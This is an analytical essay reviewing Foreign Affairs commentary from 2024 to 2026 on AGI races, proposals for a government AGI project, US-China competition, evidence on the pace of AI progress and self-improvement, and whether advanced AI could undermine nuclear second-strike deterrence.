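# Foreign Affairs essays on AGI, superintelligence and national security, 2024–2025

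## The essays, their authors and the proposals they answered

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published the magazine *Foreign Affairs* since 1922. Its readers include officials, and former officials write for it, often to argue with their successors. Between November 2024 and January 2026, the magazine ran at least ten essays on what very capable AI would mean for American power. Most were by people who had recently worked in the White House, the Pentagon or the State Department.

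In October 2023, *Foreign Affairs* published *The Path to AI Arms Control*, in which Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents that support today's world order. By late 2024, the leading AI companies were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some people in Washington wanted the government to make sure that America built it first.

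### What the essays mean by AGI and superintelligence

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all of them. The essayists use roughly these definitions but differ on how capable AI must be to meet them.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, comes closest to the usual sense of AGI. In *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* (2025), he writes of systems "equaling or surpassing humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks", but then compares them to millions of brilliant minds working at machine speed, a good deal more than the equal of one person. A few months later, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a public summary of their joint essay, Kahl and Mitre described AGI as a hypothetical AI that could outthink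 the smartest humans. That AGI would already count as superintelligent in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie require only that a superintelligent AI be more intelligent than a human.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, add a second condition in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and is also capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it does the research that produces better AI. Arguments about a decisive lead depend heavily on this second condition. If AI speeds up its own development, a head start of a few months may grow until nobody can close it. Otherwise, the leader has a very good product but is only some months ahead of its rival.

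Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both specialists in military technology, treat the lack of an agreed definition of AGI as a reason for doubt. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), they take AGI to be AI that thinks at least as well as people do and can also learn things it was never taught, but they object that researchers disagree on the definition, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay made the same complaint outside the magazine in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), where he found definitions running from human-level intelligence to a new form of transhuman life. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't prove as much as Horowitz and Kahn need, because officials can recognise that one country's systems are far ahead of another's without a definition of AGI. Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, two former White House officials,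 avoid the problem in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) by setting out a whole national AI policy without using the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence".

### The case for a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published online in June 2024. In the chapter *The Project*, he forecasts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

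Aschenbrenner expects officials to act on AI as their predecessors did on the atomic bomb, slowly at first and then suddenly. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but colleagues dismissed the idea. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began only that December. The trigger for sudden action on AI might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, one that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs.

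Aschenbrenner thinks the resulting project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and need not mean nationalisation. It might be a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the big cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Private firms would take up the civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing moved from bombers to the 707 airliner.

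Aschenbrenner's main reason for not leaving this to the companies is espionage. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode it, has the model, and he thinks no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese intelligence alone. He also objects to putting what may be the most powerful weapon in the world under the command of a chief executive or a nonprofit board. On safety, he argues that competing labs will be tempted to push on when their tests give ambiguous warnings, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to delay. The same lead would let Washington enforce a nonproliferation regime on everyone else.

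Aschenbrenner insists that the main claim is descriptive: the project is coming whether anyone likes it or not. But much of the chapter reads as advocacy, and it calls the project the only sane option. The history of how governments react to shocks can help support the forecast, but the recommendation depends on whether a secret state programme would handle superintelligence better than regulated private labs, and Aschenbrenner admits to having no confidence in the government's competence. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the thesis. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing. It invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion.

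Five months after the series came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made the idea the top recommendation in its 2024 annual report. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), which criticises the idea, quotes the Commission's call for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch, money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top defence-priority rating for their supplies. This plan was closer to the contractor arrangement Aschenbrenner described than to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

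AI Frontiers points out that the original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's dollars, while the private investors behind Stargate, a data-centre venture that President Trump endorsed in January 2025, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. With so much private money promised, anyone defending a state project had to show what the state would bring besides funding, such as secrecy, electricity or the power to make rivals cooperate.

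### The Trump administration's language of dominance

Trump kept the goal of winning an AI race but mostly stopped defining victory as reaching AGI. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) recounts that when he returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Within days he signed a new order, with the stated aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Kahl and Mitre's *The Real AI Race* (2025) opens with that aim and two later statements by administration officials. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would remain the "gold standard worldwide". In May David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

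The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its title appears as "Winning the Race" in Arbel and Tokson and as "Winning the AI Race" in Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). Kahl reads it as a claim that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

But the administration had its own definition of winning. Sacks said that America wins if the world runs on American chips and software. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Horowitz and Kahn note that the Action Plan may avoid explicitly mentioning AGI. By contrast, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the country was at "the start of a new Manhattan Project" on AI, according to The Week's *The artificial general intelligence dilemma* (2025).

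The essayists were answering two different positions. Selling advanced chips abroad makes sense if the goal is market share, but much less sense if the chips could help someone else reach AGI first. An argument against a crash programme for AGI therefore does not apply to Sacks's position, and some of the essays address only one of the two.

Horowitz and Kahn cite the Commission's proposal and reject it. Sullivan and Feldman list a "Manhattan Project 2.0" as an option to consider in one of their eight possible futures. Buchanan and Collins write that AI doesn't need to be developed under strict state control the way nuclear weapons were, though they want government and industry to work much more closely together. None of the three essays mentions Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of the Manhattan Project comparison.

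### The essays and who wrote them

Other contributors came at the subject from further off. Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, argued in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* (2024) that governments and companies were racing without a clear picture of what winning would look like. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, wanted officials to prepare for an AI-driven crisis whether or not they believed the more dramatic forecasts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani took on nuclear weapons in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*

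In order of publication, the ten essays are:

| Essay | Authors | Date | Posts held | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie | November 2024 | Secretary of state; chief executive of Google; Microsoft executive | Fear of a rival's superintelligence pushes states to put speed and secrecy ahead of safety |
| *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* | Goujon | Late December 2024 | Analyst, Rhodium Group | The race is a contest over world order, and escalating controls could set off a wider conflict |
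| *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* | Kahl | January 2025 | Under secretary of defense for policy | Trump must build on Biden's work to stay ahead of China |
| *The Real AI Race* | Kahl and Mitre | July 2025 | As above; Pentagon strategist, then RAND | There are at least five races, and AGI is only one of them |
| *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* | Chorev and Predd | July 2025 | State Department policy planner; RAND engineer | Washington should plan now for AI-driven geopolitical crises |
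| *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* | Winter-Levy and Lalwani | August 2025 | Carnegie Endowment fellow; White House technology director | AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, but fear that it might is dangerous |
| *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* | Horowitz and Kahn | September 2025 | Deputy assistant secretary of defense; Georgetown analyst | Chasing AGI distracts from putting existing AI to use |
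| *The AI Grand Bargain* | Buchanan and Collins | November/December 2025 | White House AI adviser; National Security Council director | The state should supply energy, talent and security, and companies should help the state use AI |
| *The Myth of the AI Race* | Kahl | January 12, 2026 | As above | Neither country will win outright, and each may lead in different fields |
| *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Sullivan and Feldman | January 27, 2026 | National security adviser; government AI developer | Policy should hold up across several possible futures |

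Eight of the ten essays have at least one author who served under Biden. The exceptions are Goujon's essay and the one by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, which appeared a year after Kissinger's death. The former officials know how the government handles AI, but several are also defending their own record. According to Transformer, which draws on reporting by *WIRED*, Buchanan was among the people behind the October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Three years later, Buchanan and Collins credit Biden with progress on chips, energy and visas for foreign scientists, and fault Trump on all three.

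No member of Trump's second administration wrote any of the ten essays, so the administration's case has to come from its orders and speeches. Nobody writing from China contributed either, so the essays give only American readings of Beijing's intentions. These readings differ, and Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether China is racing for the AI frontier at all.

Some of the authors also had ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Craig Mundie had been a senior executive at Microsoft. Buchanan discloses advising AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. The same essay cites Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses, and asks the government to help get that power built. Its other named source on the shortage is the chief executive of Amazon, which also sells AI. Both companies may well be right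 about the electricity, but a reader would want the figure from a source that doesn't stand to benefit from the new power.

RAND, the research institute where Mitre, Chorev and Predd work, has less direct ties. Transformer reports that RAND has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is concerned with catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

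## Whether there is one race, and whether the state should run it

Self-improvement could turn a narrow lead in AI into a large one. If two countries follow the same path of AI progress three months apart, and capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 19 percent more capable at any given moment. If AI then takes over the research and capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's systems eight times as capable as the follower's. Much of the urgency in Aschenbrenner's case for a government project comes from this possibility, and the Commission's call for a new Manhattan Project makes most sense if self-improvement can really have this effect.

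Even so, a large lead is not necessarily permanent. In the example, the follower still reaches every level three months later. For the lead to last, the follower has to run out of something it needs, such as chips, or the leader has to use its three months to stop the follower. Sullivan and Feldman recognize this, writing that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to prevent others from getting there. The argument therefore depends on forecasts of both the technology and what a government would dare to do with a brief advantage. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks AI is important but doubts the "decisive strategic advantage" and sees no race with a clear end point.

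### Kahl's several races

Kahl and Mitre accept that there is a race to AGI and that the United States is narrowly ahead, partly because of export controls. But they count at least four other races that winning this one would not settle: one to bring AI into national security agencies, one to bring it into the economy, one to build the technology stack that other countries run on (chips, data centres and standards), and a race to the bottom on safety that both sides should want to avoid.

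They think America is weaker in all of these. Its security agencies lack early access to new models, buy slowly and resist changing how they work, while Beijing can use state mandates to push commercial technology into its armed forces. American companies excel at software but have fallen behind in manufacturing. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast interview, Kahl said that China installed 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000. China's ageing workforce also makes it easier for Beijing to welcome automation. Abroad, American firms invest where customers are rich or numerous, while China offers poorer countries a package of adequate models, subsidised data centres, and the roads and power stations to support them. Kahl and Mitre want tax credits for AI in industry and government-backed finance for projects in countries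 the market neglects.

Those who believe in a single decisive race can reply that a country with superintelligence would soon win the other races too, because it could design better robots and cheaper data centres. Kahl answers in the podcast that somebody still has to build the factory or the missile. Factories take years to build, so his answer is good if the lead lasts months but much weaker if it lasts a decade. The argument for several races works best if rivals can keep catching up. Kahl and Mitre expect that they can, and write that being first may not prove decisive as frontier models become more accessible.

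Kahl's emphasis shifted. In January 2025 he urged Trump to protect America's lead. A year later, in *The Myth of the AI Race*, he argued that the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms lead in the most advanced AI services and Chinese firms lead in cheaper models and in putting AI into machines and infrastructure. By then he thought the best Chinese models were almost as good as American ones for much everyday work, such as translation and routine code.

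The same essay puts the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 percent and the Chinese share at around 10 percent. In the podcast two months earlier, Kahl gave 75 and 15 percent, for high-end compute only. He told Chivvis that the gap was months in models but probably years in chips, since China's best chips were 60 to 70 percent as good as those Nvidia made in 2022.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the essay's title. If compute determines who reaches superintelligence, a seven-to-one advantage could decide the contest. Kahl's conclusion follows only if factories and foreign markets matter about as much as frontier AI does. It also depends partly on American policy. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl thinks the decision makes a divided outcome more likely, but Washington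 could have kept that part of its lead by not allowing the sales.

Goujon, writing earlier, argued that middle powers and technology companies want a world that neither Washington nor Beijing controls, and will build AI outside the rivalry if they can. She also worried that, as American controls tighten, a cornered China will escalate by seeking leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so a crisis there would threaten the advantage that the controls protect.

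### A bargain with industry

Buchanan and Collins start from the fact that private companies developed AI this far with little public money. Nuclear weapons had no immediate commercial use, so the state had to pay for them. AI had customers early, and it ran on cloud computing, which companies understood better than the government did. According to the CFR, the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

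The companies have enough money, but Buchanan and Collins think they need things that only a government can provide or speed up, above all electricity. Anthropic estimates the need at 50 gigawatts by 2028. Buchanan and Collins point out that the United States added almost no net power between 2005 and 2020. It added more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office, but China has installed over 90 in a single month. They want companies to pay for the new plants and Washington to clear the permits and grid connections. Otherwise, American firms may train their best models in the Gulf, where a host government could switch off the power during a dispute.

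The government can also ease or worsen the shortage of AI talent. A Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers.

Buchanan and Collins share much of Aschenbrenner's fear of espionage but propose a milder remedy. They worry about the theft of model weights and of algorithmic tricks that get more out of each chip, which would be especially valuable to a country short of chips. The government would share intelligence about hacking attempts with companies, help them vet foreign recruits and advise them on security. Companies doing national security work would have to meet standards like those for defence contractors. In return, the companies would help the armed forces and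 spy agencies use AI. To show that use matters as well as invention, Buchanan and Collins note that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany learned to use it first.

Buchanan and Collins take the nineteenth-century railroads as their model. Private companies planned and built most of the lines, while the government arranged permits and set rules on track gauges, air brakes and the coupling of cars. This fits the economics of AI much better than the comparison with the atomic bomb does. It is less reassuring about timing, because Congress didn't require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, some sixty years after the first American lines opened, and Buchanan and Collins expect officials to face very tight deadlines. They are also vague about what the companies would have to do. The safety testing they praise is voluntary, and they don't say what happens if a company refuses.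 They also don't show that advice and shared intelligence would keep out a determined foreign spy agency.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman try to avoid betting on any one forecast by describing eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress hits limits for a while and AI is much better in some fields than others. The second is whether catching up will be easy or hard. It will be easy if rivals can steal weights or use distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one, and hard if the frontier depends on scarce chips, data and expertise. The third is whether China is really racing for the frontier or plans to copy breakthroughs and sell them cheaply.

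| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Washington's main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that worries other countries |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences while staying at the frontier |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to prepare safeguards |
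| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Keep up research and get AI into wide use |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | Spread the gains and share safe systems |
| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems before Chinese ones |
| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default |

A government crash programme looks reasonable in very few of these worlds. The authors write that in World One Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money, military-style secrecy and perhaps wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry. Even there they leave open whether one organisation should do the work or several labs should compete. In World Two China isn't racing, so they think the United States could probably do without a crash programme.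 In World Three rivals would quickly copy whatever a single national champion built, so the champion would add little security. The authors propose no crash programme for the worlds without superintelligence.

Sullivan and Feldman think the value of export controls varies from world to world. In World One, they would tighten controls across the whole chip supply chain, as far as they can be enforced. In World Five, controls still slow China down, but Washington has to avoid hampering American sales elsewhere. In World Three, where catching up is easy, controls are nearly useless if the reason is that China has good chips of its own, but they delay China somewhat if it relies on theft or distillation. In World Seven, controls might backfire, because China would copy American technology anyway while American firms lost ground abroad.

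The H200 sales are therefore defensible in World Seven and a serious mistake in World One. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to ask which policies they could reverse if the forecast changed. The controls do well by that test, because Washington can relax them later but cannot take back chips it has sold. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying chips to China speeds up the development of Chinese chips, and Washington could not reverse that either.

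A larger problem is that the framework contains no probabilities. Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it and then hedge against the worst cases. Two officials could agree about what to do in every world and still disagree about a Manhattan Project, because one gives World One a 5 percent chance and the other gives it 40 percent. Sullivan and Feldman don't say how much of a sensible policy for the most likely world officials should give up to hedge. If losing in World One would mean losing for good, even a small chance of it can seem to justify almost any sacrifice, which revives the argument for a decisive race.

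The three questions affect one another, as the essay concedes. Export controls help determine how hard it is to catch up. Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, which would turn World Two into World One. An American crash programme could have the same effect sooner by convincing Beijing that the race was on, and it would give Beijing a reason to sabotage the project. The matrix is more useful for identifying people's assumptions. Aschenbrenner's proposal belongs in World One, whereas Sacks's wish to put American chips everywhere fits World Seven or Eight.

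### The evidence of late 2026

There is now better evidence on how easily China can follow. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, with the first public proprietary model that had an equal score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of AI capability, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026.

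Those gaps are shorter than US officials had assumed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that officials took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, then cut its estimate from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

However, public scores may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months on hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka also warns that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true gap is probably longer than three months, but even eight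 to ten months is small for a country with a seventh of its rival's compute, so for now catching up looks closer to easy than to hard.

The pace of progress is harder to judge. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

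The break in the loss trend may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then seems to have applied two years of research at once. If so, the line should flatten once the backlog is gone, but there is less than a year of data, which is too little to show whether it will. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

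METR also looked for self-improvement more directly, in an 11-week study of Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

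The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's speedup in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, roughly doubling their rate of progress. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from the same technique later, and if so, its AI contributed less to the speedup.

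If METR is right, better AI has started to speed up AI research, but this feedback loop will not necessarily run away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he is less sure that an explosion would follow. He argues that a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views of bottlenecks, though compute could still hold research back later.

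The evidence is thinnest on China's intentions. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. It finds that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in AGI. The lower spending may be a strategy, but a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips would spend less on them even if it were pursuing AGI.

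The evidence as a whole makes it less likely that we are in one of the four worlds where AI soon levels off. Among the other worlds, it favours World Three or World Four, where superintelligence is possible and easy to copy. Neither gives much reason for a single state project, but both would justify protecting model weights, as Buchanan and Collins want, and spending a good deal on defences against other countries' AI.

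Compute could still change the answer. Once AI does most of the research, the size of a country's research workforce depends on how many AI systems it can run, and American firms have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. Catching up might therefore become hard just as self-improvement takes hold, which would turn World Three into World One. The first sign would be Chinese models falling further behind, but their lag at release has not grown. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind.

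## Whether advanced AI would end nuclear deterrence

The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear weapons to limit the power of a lead in AI in the same way. As long as a rival can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, known as a second-strike capability, no country can dictate to it on matters over which it would risk nuclear war. If AI took that capability away, the country leading in AI could dictate almost anything. In Sullivan and Feldman's World One, where superintelligence is near and hard to copy, how much a country would lose by coming second depends mostly on whether AI can eliminate second-strike capabilities.

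The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives AGI. If deterrence fails, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because nuclear states will take desperate risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

The first half of the dilemma offers limited comfort because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If China alone had AGI, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. A country could therefore lose a great deal of influence even with its nuclear arsenal intact.

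### Finding every weapon

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike. It could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could manage the first, using better sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

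Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, Winter-Levy said AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up surface wakes. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found.

But radar barely penetrates seawater. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones can't operate for long or communicate far without revealing their position. A country can also protect its submarines by jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine as a decoy, or keeping its boats in guarded waters near home. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines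 to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviets were slow to adapt. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once. If submarines became similarly easy to track today, it would be worse for the United States than for its rivals, because the United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea.

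Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look like a better target for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training software to recognize them. An attacker would typically bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area also saves warheads.

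However, the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive faster, send fewer radio signals or feed false data into channels that American intelligence monitors. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may even help the side that is hiding. AI could act as a "fog of war machine", as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his argument.

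Locating every one of a country's mobile launchers is much harder than locating most of them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The attacker would miss five on average, and the chance of locating all 100 would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. That chance rises to about 37 percent if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of locating each launcher, and to about 90 percent at 99.9 percent. This calculation is not Winter-Levy and Lalwani's.

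Even in the last case, there is a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives. The attacker also has to know that its reliability is 99.9 percent and not 99 percent. Establishing that with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. But the attacker can't check whether it has located the launchers correctly, because only the rival's army knows where they are.

But the calculation also shows why a large lead in AI could weaken deterrence. The chance of destroying every launcher stays near zero as detection improves from poor to very good, then climbs steeply over the last few percentage points. A state could be safe for decades and then lose most of that safety when a rival deploys one new generation of sensors. Real misses would also tend to cluster, because a decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it again. Clustering makes destroying every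 launcher more likely than the calculation implies, but it also makes failure much worse, since dozens of launchers might survive.

Theorists and policymakers disagree about how close to perfect an attack has to be. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who takes that view would need much less from AI to consider an attack worthwhile. Winter-Levy treats the disagreement as a political question that technology can't settle.

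### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from getting through. AI could help it track mobile and airborne command posts, aim weapons at early-warning satellites and, above all, break into computer networks. The risk of such break-ins grows as states replace old analogue and wired equipment with digital systems.

The American command system has more than 150 parts, which use different technologies so that no single failure disables them all. Russia, China and the United States have some command bunkers under at least 700 metres of rock, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them, so knowing their location would not help an attacker much. A cyberattack would need lasting access to a state's best-protected networks, and the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network. If the state discovered the intruder, it might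 conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain orders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it altogether.

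Missile defence has to track and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But the software would have to learn from data on the rival's missiles and decoys, and the rival can hide or falsify that data during its tests. Decoys also cost much less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, Washington has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a smuggled bomb or Poseidon, the nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing.

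### Fear of being vulnerable

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, but the moves that preserve it are dangerous. A state that fears for its launchers may build more warheads and let crews decide when to fire, so that they need fewer radio messages. A state that fears for its command system may cut steps between warning and launch. Each change makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, especially in countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

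Goldstein and Salib imagine worse outcomes. More countries might adopt automatic retaliation systems like Perimeter. A weak state might even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent. These things could happen even if AI can't disarm anyone, as long as a government believes that it soon might. This is why Winter-Levy and Lalwani want officials to be careful about calling AI a decisive weapon.

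An arms race was already under way in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also lists France's plan to enlarge its arsenal, a Chinese missile test in the Pacific and Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme. The war in Ukraine and China's nuclear build-up, rather than AI, explain much of this. But fear of AI would now add to an arms race with fewer legal limits than before.

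### A lead large enough to matter

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says he believes second strikes have been protected mostly because they are too expensive to counter. He compares the price of each weapon one side adds with what the other side must spend to cancel it out. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to outspend the attacker ten to one. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

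Pimpale expects AI to do most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make an attack easier for a leader to consider.

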